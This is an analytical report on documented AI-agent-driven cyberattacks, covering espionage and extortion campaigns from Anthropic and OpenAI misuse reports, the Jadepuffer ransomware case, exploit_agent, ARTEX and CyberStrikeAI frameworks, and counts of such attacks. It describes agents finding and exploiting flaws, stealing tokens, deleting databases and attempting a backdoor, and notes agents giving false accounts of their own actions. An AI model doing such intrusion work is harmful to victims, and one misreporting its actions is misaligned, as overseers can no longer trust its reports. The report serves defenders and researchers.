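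Another affiliate broke into an online software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. In about 34 hours, it also copied more than 2,100 sets of access tokens, which keep users logged in, from more than 40 organisations. AI agents did nearly all of this work, according to Anthropic.

The tokens came from a store of login sessions, apparently the software company's own, so one successful intrusion would have exposed all of them. The numbers therefore do not represent 40 separate break-ins in a day and a half. Anthropic does not report how many of the tokens the affiliate used. The case shows how quickly agents can exploit access to a company that supplies many others, but it gives little idea of how quickly they could get into 40 companies with no common supplier.

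People still chose the victims and ran the extortion. In one of the more serious cases, the operators stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to pressure the company to pay. The only evidence for some of their other successes is their own claims. They said they could control electric car charging in the homes of an energy company's customers, and one attacker said that two companies he had extorted had also paid him bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000. The agents did some of their work through AI accounts stolen from victims.

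Without AI, the operators would have needed people who could learn each victim's systems, write programs to extract the data and sort through the results. Skilled criminals did all of this before agents existed, and ShinyHunters became notorious for it. Anthropic gives no timings for the group's earlier thefts, which could have served as a baseline for measuring how much AI helped. The company does report that individual operators handled dozens of victims in parallel, which suggests that AI mainly increased the number of attacks one person could run at once.

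The criminals still made careless mistakes when they used agents. The French-speaking operator exposed the address of one of his servers and several of the access codes for his messaging channels. Such mistakes help investigators, and an agent that works quickly can also spread them quickly.

### Students and a supply of possible zero-days

GTG-10007 was a group of Chinese-speaking operators, probably based in Changsha, who targeted about 50 organisations around the world. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* credits the group's automated search for software flaws to two Chinese undergraduates. According to Anthropic, the group included other operators besides the two undergraduates, who attended a school of computer and communication engineering. One of the students had interned at a security company and was interviewing elsewhere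 for a job in offensive hacking. They were not novices, though they had less experience than a state's best hackers.

The group's agents searched for flaws in security software and in network appliances, such as the devices that carry traffic in and out of an organisation's network. An agent took apart a copy of the product's software, formed a hypothesis about a flaw, wrote an exploit and tested it in the group's laboratory, revising it until it worked. The agents kept working while the operators were away. One such workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. In separate research, the group found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product and confirmed them in its laboratory.

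Some of these possible flaws may not be real or serious, since many of the flaws that Claude models reported to open-source maintainers were duplicates, harmless or less serious than the model estimated. But an attacker who can test an exploit on a copy of the target soon learns which findings are real. The work therefore meets both of Heelan's conditions for using agents on an industrial scale.

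GTG-10007 searched for vulnerabilities in much the same way as legitimate developers do, but it kept its working exploits in a private collection. This let it skip the reviewing, reporting and patching that slow lawful projects. Freedom from rules gave the group an advantage, even though its model was no better.

Other agents surveyed foreign government networks or wrote malicious software. In larger jobs, a lead agent divided the work among many helpers. Thirteen agents ran on a schedule without human involvement, collecting public material such as US military contract notices. They were among the most autonomous agents in Anthropic's report, but reading public websites is not a cyberattack, and an operation can be highly automated even if its most harmful parts are not.

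The operators developed these workflows, used their output and took part in the intrusions themselves. Anthropic says this hands-on work was confined to victims in China. Yet the group also obtained names, telephone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency, presumably through its automated workflows, though Anthropic does not explain how. The group also stole student data from an education-technology company and gained access to a retailer's live systems.

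Without AI, finding flaws in security products takes specialists in reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions without its source code. The group would have needed several of them to keep up research on a number of products, as well as developers and people to run the intrusions. Of the three cases, this one gives the strongest hint that AI raised the attackers' skill, because one would not normally expect students to produce so much of this research. It is only a hint because Anthropic does not describe how experienced the other operators were or what any of them had achieved before.

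### Skill, success and autonomy across the cases

Anthropic concludes that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". The three cases above support this only weakly, because they involved a probable state service, affiliates of an established criminal collective and a group with some professional training. A fourth case in the report supports it better. In spring 2026, a lone French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers. The hacktivist used agents to find and exploit weaknesses, got into at least four websites through a previously undocumented flaw, and took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a campaign-management platform.

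The hacktivist also built a search engine for exposing opponents' personal details and loaded it with tens of millions of records from earlier breaches and the new thefts. Anthropic considers the search engine one of its clearest examples of AI-assisted programming in an attack on privacy. The company also doesn't say here how skilled the hacktivist was beforehand.

The cases also give a rough idea of how often the attacks worked.

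| Campaign | Organisations targeted | Successes reported |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | About 30 | A handful of break-ins |
| GTG-20006 | More than 20 | Email stolen from at least eight organisations, and other thefts |
| GTG-10007 | About 50 | Three described |
| Lone hacktivist | 42 | Access to at least 14 |

The hacktivist got into a third of the targets, and the three successes described for GTG-10007 would be 6% of its targets. These rates can't be used to compare the attackers' skill, because a "target" may be an organisation that an agent scanned once or one that it attacked for weeks. Both rates are far above the one success in 2,500 attempts that the hypothetical mass criminal needed to break even, but they are rates per organisation, and an agent may make many attempts on one organisation.

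If attackers give agents more autonomy when failures do them less harm, criminals should supervise agents lightly, and spies should keep people in charge inside a victim's network. Anthropic's cases largely fit this expectation. Anthropic places the ShinyHunters affiliates and the hacktivist at the most autonomous end of its range, with agents working on several victims for hours or days with little supervision. In GTG-20006's operations against victims' networks, by contrast, a person made each targeting decision. A provider's records are unusually useful for this comparison because a provider can notice intrusions that victims miss.

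GTG-1002 fits the argument less well, because it was state-backed but accepted more risk than expected. Its agents moved through victims' networks by themselves, though people had to approve the use of stolen passwords and access to particularly sensitive systems. The group may have thought the speed was worth the risk, or trusted its few approval points to prevent serious mistakes. The most cautious spies may also avoid American providers altogether, in which case Anthropic's records over-represent the bold ones.

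More autonomous operations were not reliably more damaging. Anthropic notes that a person directed every step in several of its most serious cases. It also says that none of the operations depended on an entirely new kind of attack. The attackers used stolen passwords, unpatched devices and deceptive emails, and AI reduced the labour this took.

The attackers also did not have the best models. Those in the cyber cases used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the company found no malicious cyber activity on its stronger Mythos and Fable models. One Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and failed each time. These findings fit the prediction that attackers would use the same models as everyone else or worse ones. However, Anthropic could have failed to detect misuse of its strongest models, and a state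 could have used a private model.

### What OpenAI has published

According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the company began publishing reports on misuse in February 2024 and had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks of accounts by October 2025. OpenAI concluded that month that the people it had banned were mostly "building AI into their existing workflows", as CyberScoop quoted the company, to make familiar methods more efficient or use them on a larger scale. This conclusion was less dramatic than the one Anthropic reached a few weeks later.

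In one case OpenAI reported, Russian-speaking criminals used several ChatGPT accounts to help write and refine programs for stealing passwords, controlling victims' computers and avoiding detection. On the scale of autonomy used earlier, the model was an adviser or an assistant, and the criminals had to use the results themselves.

OpenAI's judgement and Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 can both be right, because OpenAI described what most of the actors it had banned were doing, while Anthropic described one exceptional operation. Anthropic also agrees that the methods were familiar. The companies differ over how much it matters that an agent can join familiar steps together. The attacker becomes only a little more productive if the agent just saves an hour of typing at each step, but if it removes the need for a specialist at each step, somebody who could not have put a team together can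 attempt the whole operation.

Later OpenAI reports are little help in deciding between these possibilities because they mainly cover other kinds of misuse. The case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) cover scams and covert influence operations, which are organised attempts to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind them. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably Chinese, that produced comments and cartoons about American technology policy. Neither group attracted much attention. The latest report, published on 8 October 2026, covers Russian and Iranian propaganda, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026).

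OpenAI's published cases do not establish that attackers have stopped using its models for intrusions. Attackers may prefer other models, OpenAI's safeguards may stop them early, or OpenAI may have missed such cases or kept them private. The February report noted that malicious users may use different AI models at different points in their work, in which case no single provider sees the whole operation. The June report adds that China's strategy for what it calls "cyber special operations" emphasises open-weight Chinese models that its operators run locally. A company's published cases would not reveal a shift to such models.

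OpenAI's view has also changed since October 2025. In April 2026, the company said in its policy plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, that malicious actors were using AI to lower barriers to entry, increase sophistication and work on a larger scale. In August, its president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *The Defender's Window*, an essay on defence, that models could increasingly automate parts of real attacks. Both statements are general and lack the case histories an outsider would need to judge how far ordinary criminals had moved beyond their old methods.

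## Attacks reconstructed from victims' and attackers' servers

An AI company sees only what an attacker does with its own models. Investigators who examine the machines used in an attack can find traces of the rest, including ordinary hacking tools and open-weight models. However, they usually start after the attack and seldom have a full transcript. A victim's server keeps logs and sometimes the attacker's code. An attacker's server may hold agents' instructions, target lists, command histories and stolen data, and some attackers carelessly leave theirs open to the internet.

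exploit_agent came to light in this way. So did an attack on Thailand's finance ministry, according to Risky Bulletin's *Western cyber agencies warn of Russian hacks of Zimbra servers*. A security researcher found an open directory of malware and logs belonging to the attackers, who had used a version of the Hermes AI agent, set to act without asking for approval. Cisco Talos' *Why metaphor may dictate your security strategy* (2026) mentions a podcast episode about the prompt logs and agent settings that attackers leave behind. The episode's title, "I pay you $200 a month!", apparently comes from an attacker's complaint to a model, which suggests that the attacker had an ordinary paid subscription.

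| What investigators find | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A victim's logs | What happened on each machine, and when | Who or what chose each step |
| Code full of explanatory comments | A language model probably wrote it | Whether a person ran it |
| A precise repair seconds after a failure | Nobody typed the repair by hand | Who set the goal and chose the victim |
| Agents' instructions on an attacker's server | How the operator meant to divide the work | Whether the system worked as intended |
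| Stolen data on an attacker's server | Some of what the attack obtained | How much the operator kept elsewhere |

Investigators have the most trouble establishing whether a person was directing the agent, because decisions made before the attack, or on a machine nobody has recovered, leave no trace in the evidence. Exposed servers are also a skewed sample, since the most careful attackers do not leave theirs exposed.

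### Telling an agent from a person

*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), from the cloud-security company Sysdig, is one of the most detailed attempts to work out who was controlling an attack. It describes an attacker who got into a server through a known flaw in Langflow, an open-source program for building AI applications. The attacker searched the server for passwords and keys, then used that server to attack a separate database server, which Clark considers the real target. There the attacker encrypted 1,342 configuration records, left a ransom note and deleted whole databases.

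The Langflow server appears to have been a decoy, because Clark mentions text planted there for an intruder to read. That would explain why Sysdig could record over 600 different pieces of code that the attacker sent. Clark gives four pieces of evidence that a language model was in control.

The code was full of comments explaining what each step was for and which databases were most valuable. People rarely write such notes in code they will use once, while language models do so by default. The comments show that a model wrote the code, but a person could have asked a chatbot for it and run it by hand.

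The timing makes that less likely. The attacker created an administrator account but could not log in to it. Thirty-one seconds later, the attacker ran 15 lines of code that deleted the faulty account and rebuilt it by a different method, and the next login worked. An ordinary script could have retried just as quickly, but it could not have diagnosed the problem unless its author had foreseen it. A person who pasted the error into a chatbot might have matched that speed once, but the same pattern recurred throughout the attack, with each correction fitting the particular failure.

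The attacker also responded to the planted text in a way that made sense only if something had read and understood it, and did so again in sessions weeks apart. This is good evidence that the attacker was not a conventional scanner, though a person could have read the text.

Clark's fourth line of evidence, the payment address in the ransom note, is much weaker. Programming manuals use the same Bitcoin address as an example, so a model could have reproduced it from its training data. But the address also belongs to a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoins, so the operator may have supplied it. Clark cannot tell which, because Sysdig never saw the agent's instructions.

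The combined evidence strongly suggests that an agent was choosing and correcting the steps inside the victim's systems. According to ITPro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'*, Clark later clarified that a person had chosen the victim, set up the servers and found the initial credentials.

*The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026) quotes Aaron Walton of the security company Expel, who complains that news reports overlooked the human operator. Sysdig had named the operator Jadepuffer, but many reports used the name for the AI. Walton thinks the operator was an amateur, because nobody saved the decryption key and the ransom note did not seem to contain the operator's own payment address. The model may have made those mistakes, but a competent extortionist would have checked for them.

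Without the key, the victim could not have recovered the encrypted records even by paying. The agent wrote in its comments that it had copied the databases elsewhere before deleting them, but Sysdig found no evidence of a copy. The comments alone don't prove that the agent made one, because a model's account of its own actions can be wrong, as Claude's false reports of working passwords were.

Clark concludes that anyone who can afford to run an agent can now run ransomware. The Jadepuffer case supports this for the destructive part of the crime, but it is weaker evidence that an unskilled person can make money this way, because extortion depends on victims believing that payment will get their data back. The attacker's gain, v in the earlier break-even formula, may have been zero in this case, however much the victim lost.

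The targets were also easy. Clark describes neglected systems with years-old flaws and unchanged factory settings, and says that none of the techniques was new. Sysdig later reported a second operation by Jadepuffer, using ransomware designed to destroy AI models, so publicity had apparently not stopped the operator.

### From a patch to a break-in

exploit_agent left a different kind of evidence. Google's analysts recovered the system itself, so they could see how it was supposed to get from a new patch to an attack without anyone approving the steps. They are less forthcoming about what it achieved. Lazzaroni (2026), in *Google découvre une véritable usine à pirater pilotée par l'IA*, notes that Google has not named the French organisations or confirmed that the attacker broke into all of them.

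Besides the patch-reading agents, the server held scripts for exploring a victim's network, guessing passwords and installing web shells, which are hidden pages that let an intruder control a website. Otto reported that one script erased rival attackers' web shells. Its author evidently wanted sole control of the hacked sites and expected other criminals to have broken in already. This suggests that the targets were poorly protected and the motive was criminal, although Google has not said who was behind the system.

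Otto describes an attack with no person involved "at any stage of the intrusion". But the sentence he quotes from Google's report claims only that attackers had fully automated "vulnerability discovery and exploitation", which covers everything up to the break-in. It does not establish that agents also explored the victims' networks and took their data. The operator had ordinary scripts for those steps, and a person could have started them. Lazzaroni describes limited human intervention and says that full autonomy has not yet been achieved.

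The choice of French media, entertainment and education sites also suggests that a person was involved. A system that monitors patches to software used worldwide would not normally target only one country and three sectors. Somebody probably gave it a list of targets or criteria for choosing them, unless the data on this server covers only some of the victims.

The Russian-language evidence consists of comments in the code, including an instruction to enter access keys for "auto-exploitation" in a configuration file instead of in a chat. Coding assistants often leave such notes for their users, so the operator may have built exploit_agent with a coding assistant. If so, the operator would have talked to the assistant in Russian. This is only a guess from the wording, and the mention of a chat might instead mean that the operator could instruct the finished system while it ran.

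exploit_agent combined frontier models with locally hosted ones, so an outsider could probably have seen the whole design only on the exposed server. Google has not published which tasks each model performed, so it is unclear whether the local models could have run the attack alone.

Google says such tools work fast but leave conspicuous traces, according to Otto. Some of those traces probably come from failed attempts. After the makers of PHP, a language that many websites run on, patched two flaws on 21 October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but most did not work. Google thinks AI probably wrote them. An automated attacker can try them all to find the few that work, but each failure may be logged. Google has also counted more exploited zero-days this year, but exploit_agent worked on flaws that already had patches.

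Noise matters little to a criminal whose main risk is losing a rented server. Google Threat Intelligence Group considers it highly likely that attackers will keep using such frameworks, because they are easy to start using and to extend. On the day of the announcement, the group's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) presented the threat together with the company's own product, Google AI Threat Defense. Google's commercial interest is a reason to read the scope of the claim carefully, but not to doubt that the server existed.

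### Attacks in hours and minutes

Attackers can use agents to work faster without handing over the whole operation. In the second quarter of 2026, a criminal broke into an organisation's cloud systems and built a framework there from a coding chatbot and written instructions. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that the framework collected thousands of passwords and access keys. The agents' traffic looked legitimate because it came from the first victim's own addresses.

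The agents ran the scans and handled technical problems without constant supervision, according to The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*. With ordinary automation, a person often has to find out why a program stopped and restart it. The attacker probably saved much of the time by avoiding those interruptions.

The whole operation took less than six hours, which CyberInsider says includes both building and launching it. But the attacker had already broken into the first victim and prepared written playbooks for the agents, so that figure leaves out some of the work. The number of stolen credentials also doesn't show how many still worked or what they were worth. The case is good evidence that a criminal with modest software can move fast, but it provides little evidence about profit.

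Attackers using ARTEX, a multi-agent penetration-testing framework, were faster still. In one case Lazzaroni describes, they got deep into a victim's systems in 15 minutes. In another sequence, ARTEX generated 27 events in 23 seconds while testing what it had permission to do on Amazon's cloud service. This was faster than a person could type but slower than many ordinary scripts, so speed alone cannot show that an agent was at work. Jadepuffer's 31-second repair is stronger evidence because it was quick and also solved a specific problem.

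*An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* gives a rough estimate of the labour an attacker saved by using agents. Unit 42, the research and incident-response arm of Palo Alto Networks, investigated a ransomware attack in which agents worked on different layers of a company's defences and used more than 50 of the techniques catalogued in MITRE ATT&CK. The investigators estimate that human teams would have needed about two weeks to do the same work. Their estimate is a professional judgement rather than a measurement, but few other cases include any baseline.

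During the ransom negotiations, the attacker told Unit 42 that frontier models and purpose-built agent frameworks had carried out the attack. The attacker had a reason to exaggerate, since a frightened victim may pay sooner. But Unit 42 also found technical evidence for the claim, according to Fidelis Security. The attacker's system had called several frontier models in parallel and passed notes between agents' sessions, and its code had the same kind of wordy comments as Jadepuffer's.

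One attempt by an agent to plant a back door in that company failed because the change, which the agent could write in seconds, needed a second person's approval, which it couldn't supply. Approval rules like this also slow down a company's own staff, and they were among the constraints that seemed earlier to put legitimate organisations at a disadvantage.

### Agents inside the network

Cisco Talos' *Is cyber missing the marque* describes UAT-10147, Chinese-speaking cybercriminals who use agents mainly after breaking in, to run operations on compromised web servers in many countries. ReversingLabs reports that their targets include government, media, technology and gaming organisations, and quotes the Talos researcher Joey Chen, who describes a shift towards "semiautonomous offensive orchestration". That description places UAT-10147 between an assistant with assigned tasks and an AI that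 runs the operation on the scale used earlier.

The group is after money, which fits the prediction that criminals would let agents act freely where spies would be more careful. Still, an agent that takes over after the break-in does not need to find a way in, and a person can choose which hacked servers it works on.

Trend Micro, a Japanese security company, found that two campaigns against government and financial organisations in Latin America used agents to drive intrusions and relied on many of the same public hacking tools. The campaigns seem to come from separate groups, one working in Spanish and the other in Portuguese. Balassone and colleagues had found in simulations that agents told to imitate different state hackers behaved much alike, which could make attacks harder to attribute. The resemblance between these two real campaigns is weak support for that finding, because people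 who use the same popular tools also resemble each other.

### Three attackers' servers in one investigation

Investigations usually describe one attack, so different uses of AI are hard to compare. Trend Micro's *ARTEXだけではない* ("Not only ARTEX", 2026) examined three attackers' servers after a series of data leaks from Japanese organisations' websites. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) describes what the servers contained.

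| Main role of the AI | When | What the investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| 44 agents ran a workflow from finding targets to writing reports | A short period in October 2026 | Tests of at least 19 organisations, at least 16 of them in Japan |
| A model helped a person plan and build tools | 24 days in August and September 2026 | Theft of land and business records, Windows credentials and email data |
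| A model helped write tools and scripts | January to October 2026 | At least six campaigns, mainly against exposed network devices and servers |

The 44 agents belonged to CyberStrikeAI, an open-source framework for penetration testing that other attackers had earlier used against Fortinet's security appliances. The agents could also produce fake login pages in Japanese. The server held a report on every organisation they tested, each in the same format with an index of the evidence. The framework apparently produced these reports for a criminal, as professional testers do for their clients.

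Trend Micro calls the work against the 19 organisations "validation activity", meaning checks on whether a weakness was real and usable, which does not show that all 19 were broken into. The clearest theft among the three cases came from the campaign that a person led, in which one victim had left a mapping server online with its default password. The most automated attacker may have stolen data without leaving proof, or may have planned to return to the best targets. On the published evidence, though, the extra automation widened the range of targets but did not increase the known damage.

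The operator who used AI only to write tools was experienced and already had well-organised methods. Such an expert may gain less from an agent than a beginner would, or may not trust one. We can't tell which from the three servers, because Trend Micro found no evidence that the same operator ran any two of them and doesn't know which models the operators used. The researchers conclude that AI has given attackers more capacity to search for poorly secured systems, which they were already doing before AI.

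### Rival claims to be first

Within about a year, three companies each announced a first in AI-run attacks. Security Today's *AI Used as Part of Sophisticated Espionage Campaign* (2025) repeats the belief that GTG-1002's campaign, which Anthropic uncovered, was the first documented large-scale attack carried out without substantial human intervention. Sysdig and Google announced theirs in 2026.

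| Case | What the investigators called new | What people still did | Role of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, November 2025 | A large-scale attack without substantial human intervention | Chose targets and approved the riskiest steps | Ran the operation |
| Jadepuffer, July 2026 | A complete extortion operation driven by a language model | Set up servers, found the first credentials and chose the victim | Ran the operation |
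| exploit_agent, November 2026 | Finding and exploiting flaws with nobody in the loop | Built, configured and started the system, and probably chose the kind of target | No person involved, from patch to break-in |

All three claims can be true because they concern different things. GTG-1002 stood out for the size of its campaign, while Jadepuffer's agent carried its attack through to a ransom demand. exploit_agent could break into a system without a person, but what its operator did afterwards is less clear. Google has not shown that exploit_agent did as much after the break-in as Jadepuffer's agent did, so the newest case is not the most autonomous at every stage.

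Google's earlier statements fit this reading. SiliconANGLE reports that the company had seen no fully autonomous attack pipelines in real use as of September 2026, two months after Sysdig's announcement. Google either did not count Jadepuffer as fully autonomous, since a person had chosen the victim, or was speaking only of attacks it had tracked itself. The National CIO Review reports a narrower claim, that Google had not seen fully autonomous exploitation of zero-days. This claim would still be true after exploit_agent, which relied on patches to locate the flaws.

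The first known attack of this kind may also not have been the first to occur, since a quiet attacker who never exposed a server could have run a similar system earlier. The Jerusalem Post's *Google reports first-ever autonomous AI cyberattack without human oversight* quotes *Politico*'s view that hackers using AI had until then often needed skill to guide a model or correct its mistakes. Some operators no longer have to supply that skill during the break-in, and this change matters much more than whether it began in November or some months before.

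### What attackers borrow

Most of these attackers built on other people's work. ARTEX, CyberStrikeAI, CAIRN and PentAGI are penetration-testing frameworks. The criminal in the six-hour case used a coding chatbot, as GTG-1002 had done on a larger scale, and the Latin American groups used public hacking tools. exploit_agent may be an exception, since Otto names no public framework as its basis, but it also relied on models that other organisations had trained.

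The attackers' own contribution was often modest. They supplied target lists, written playbooks and the connections between tools, and they let the agents act on systems without the owners' consent. Unlike lawful testers, they did not need a contract, limits on which machines to touch or assurance that nothing would break.

The attacker who customised PentAGI improved on the framework they had downloaded. Attackers who can do this depend less on legitimate developers than those who use frameworks as they are and have to wait for someone to publish a better one.

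Defenders benefit from this dependence because they can also run a public framework against their own systems and learn which traces it leaves before a criminal uses it on them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) includes advice for organisations on protecting themselves against ARTEX and similar frameworks. Such advice is harder to write for private tools, which defenders may see only after an attack. The advice will also go out of date quickly if attackers can get agents to rewrite the borrowed parts, as GTG-20006 did with its malware.

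## How common agent-run attacks are: counts, surveys and forum studies

Investigators tend to publish the cases that surprised them. A growing list of such cases could mean that agent-run attacks have become common, or only that more people are looking for them. The best way to find out would be to examine a random sample of recent intrusions, each equally closely, and count those in which an agent chose the steps. The available figures are for things that are easier to count, such as accounts banned by a provider, attacks reported by victims, or servers running a particular framework.

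### What the holders of 832 banned accounts asked for

Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for malicious cyber activity. The researchers chose them from a larger number of bans because those accounts had left enough detail to classify. For each account, they summarised what its holder had done, identified the techniques and matched them to MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. This produced 13,873 observations across 482 techniques and all 14 tactics.

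A user who asks only one suspicious question leaves little activity to classify, so the sample probably over-represents frequent and persistent users. The percentages below describe a selected group of Claude's misusers, and attackers in general may behave differently.

| What the holder used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Writing malicious software | 67.3% |
| Disguising code or files from security products | 64.7% |
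| Collecting data from a machine | 55.9% |
| Disabling or weakening security tools | 54.9% |
| Moving between machines inside a network | 6.5% |

The categories overlap, because the median account holder used Claude for 16 techniques. Four out of five used Claude Code, which is an agent, but most of them wanted it to do a programmer's work before the attack, writing malicious software that is hard to detect. Using an agent is therefore far more common than letting one run an attack.

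The study's best indication of how many people had an agent carry out an attack is the 54 accounts (6.5%) that used Claude to move through a network. This is a rough measure, because it includes people who only wanted advice on doing so and leaves out anyone whose agent broke into a website and stopped there.

### How Anthropic scored the risk

Guru and colleagues gave each account a score from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points were for the attacker's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection. Another 35 were for how much the model could help with the requested harm and whether the attacker used it through an interface that allows automation. The last 30 were for actual or possible impact.

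Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero in any of them makes the score zero. Suppose somebody scores 30 for intent and skill, 30 for the model's help and zero for impact, because the malware works but has no known victim yet. Multiplying these scores gives zero, while adding them gives 60. Guru and colleagues chose addition so that such people would still attract attention. As a result, a high score shows how worrying the misuse is but does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

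The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Requests also shifted somewhat from preparing attacks to working inside a victim's systems. Observations of attackers listing the accounts on a network rose by 8.9%, and observations of automated data copying rose by 6.2%. Observations of tool development fell by 12%, and those of deceptive messages fell by 8.6%. These changes are modest, and the most common techniques stayed much the same.

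Guru and colleagues conclude that more attackers are using AI and that what they do with it carries more risk. They concede that better detection may explain part of the rise in scores. The scoring method could also explain some of it, because the same request made a year later to a more capable model could score higher for the model's help. A small general rise in scores can push many accounts over a threshold if they were already close to it. The share of risky accounts in a selected sample can also grow while the number of attackers stays constant.

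### Why skill was a poor guide

Technical skill and range of methods, which security teams usually use to judge attackers, were of little help in this sample. When Guru and colleagues removed skill from the score, the correlation between skill and the remaining score was only 0.28, so skill accounted for about 8% of the variation. The correlation for the number of techniques was 0.27.

Using Claude to move between machines was the strongest marker of risk. The 54 accounts used this way had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. GTG-1002, the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign, received the maximum score of 100. The researchers attribute this to orchestration, the ability of the group's framework to chain the stages of an attack together. An operator with such a framework needs less skill at each stage, which would explain why skill predicts so little.

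The evidence for orchestration is weaker than the evidence against skill. ATT&CK has no entry for orchestration, so the researchers could not count it across all 832 accounts, and they rely heavily on GTG-1002 as an example. The result for movement inside networks also partly reflects how the score works, since an attacker already inside a network will naturally rate higher for impact.

Skill may also matter more than the correlation suggests. Claude graded skill from each person's prompts and use of tools, so it could mistake an expert who asks short questions and does the difficult parts elsewhere for a beginner. Such errors weaken the measured correlation even when the underlying relationship is strong.

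### Switzerland's first five cases

Governments receive reports from victims whichever model the attacker used, so their figures do not depend on one provider's records. On 24 November 2026, Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced the country's first confirmed attacks with AI agents. According to the NCSC's *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*, the agents had got into the victim's systems in every case then known. Two days later, the NCSC's director, Florian Schütz, told the broadcaster SRF that there had been five attacks, four of them successful. Three of the five targeted operators of critical infrastructure, and two of those succeeded, as reported by Constantin (2026) in *Swiss cyber chief*. There were no major outages.

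The agency has not explained why an unsuccessful attack joined the count. Perhaps another report came in between the two announcements.

Four successes in five cases are compatible with any true success rate from about 28% to 99%. Selection bias is a bigger problem than the small sample, because organisations usually investigate after a break-in, while a failed attempt may look like the automated scanning that every website receives.

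The success rate was much lower in a campaign where outsiders could count the attempts. Beginning on 25 September 2026, one hacker's agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites and succeeded at about 100, or roughly 8% (Forlini, 2026, *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*). If the agents in Switzerland succeeded at the same rate, their four successes would imply nearly 50 attempts, most of them unreported.

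The same campaign gives real values for part of the break-even formula. The hacker spent about $5,000 on using models, or around $4 per website and $50 per break-in. Leaving aside detection and other costs, the campaign would be profitable if the average break-in earned more than $50.

Switzerland's cyber agency (NCSC, or BACS in German) received 29,006 voluntary reports and 145 mandatory ones in the second half of 2025, according to its half-yearly report, *Halbjahresbericht 2025/II* (2026). Five attacks are negligible next to the voluntary reports, but those cover far more than break-ins. The mandatory reports are a closer match for the three attacks on critical infrastructure, because its operators have had to report cyberattacks since April 2025 (NCSC, *Cyberthreat level remains high*, 2026). The agency received about 24 mandatory reports a month, so three attacks with agents would be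 about an eighth of a normal month's total.

Even that comparison is rough, because the two figures come from different years and all five cases were reported within a few days. The cluster might reflect a new wave of attacks, or victims might have just learned what to look for, since the NCSC now gives operators of critical infrastructure technical help in recognising such tools.

Other governments have described the same trend without giving figures. Britain's cyber agency has seen "a marked rise in AI-assisted cyber attacks" since September 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Italy's incident-response team has observed agents breaking into a large number of systems within a few hours. These agencies have no security products to sell and see attacks from many sources, so their agreement is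 good evidence that the number is rising. We can't tell from their accounts what share of all attacks agents now carry out, and "AI-assisted" may include attacks in which a person did most of the work.

### Counting copies of an attack framework

Some researchers count attackers' infrastructure instead. ARTEX, the penetration-testing framework used in some of the fastest recorded intrusions, needs a web console on its operator's server, and many operators leave the console publicly visible. Researchers found 8,427 of these consoles between 1 June and 24 November 2026, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). About 4,200 were online in the final week.

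Check Point, an Israeli security company, reported a much lower figure in *Inside ARTEX* (2026), published on 5 November. It found 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX at some point, of which 1,608 were still live. The two counts may not conflict, because Check Point may have counted a few weeks before it published. New consoles were appearing at 900 to 1,300 a week from early October, and at that pace the larger study's running total would have passed 2,557 around 20 October.

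Neither total is a count of attackers, because many consoles belong to researchers and authorised testers, and an operator who moves to a new address is counted twice. Half of the consoles disappeared within about eight days, which suggests that many people tried the software briefly. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that at least a tenth of the roughly 1,400 installations found in another search were running alongside other malicious tools. That would be at least 140 servers with a stronger sign of criminal use, although professional testers also keep hacking tools on their servers.

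The Swiss NCSC says the number of attack agents reachable online has almost doubled since October, but this figure has the same limitation. It describes how many people have installed such tools, and some of them will never attack anyone. But none of these counts include operators who hide their consoles behind a firewall.

### Ten open databases

Check Point's researchers could also see how some people were using ARTEX, because ten of the installations they found had exposed their entire databases. According to *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (Gibson, 2026), these databases recorded the models each operator had chosen, the instructions they had given and the steps the agents had taken. Most operators set a goal and afterwards only checked on progress, asked whether a target had been compromised or changed a priority.

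In one campaign against cryptocurrency businesses, the operator gave AI agents 292 objectives and no further instructions. The agents exchanged 400,791 messages, about 1,370 per objective, and recorded 230 findings. They discovered serious vulnerabilities but earned the operator nothing. In some cases they mistook a normal reply from an online service for proof that they had stolen money.

This is direct evidence that criminals let agents work for long periods without supervision, and it fits the argument that attackers delegate most freely where failure has few consequences for them. It also shows why a count of agents' activity is a poor measure of harm. *AI is Handling Cyber Attacks for Criminals* (Mousicos, 2026) describes the 292 objectives as targets, but the number of victims is unclear because an operator can set several objectives for the same organisation.

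The ten installations are 0.6% of those that were live, and they are not a random sample. Their operators had left their own databases unprotected, and people that careless may also supervise their agents less than others do. More competent criminals might intervene more often and make money.

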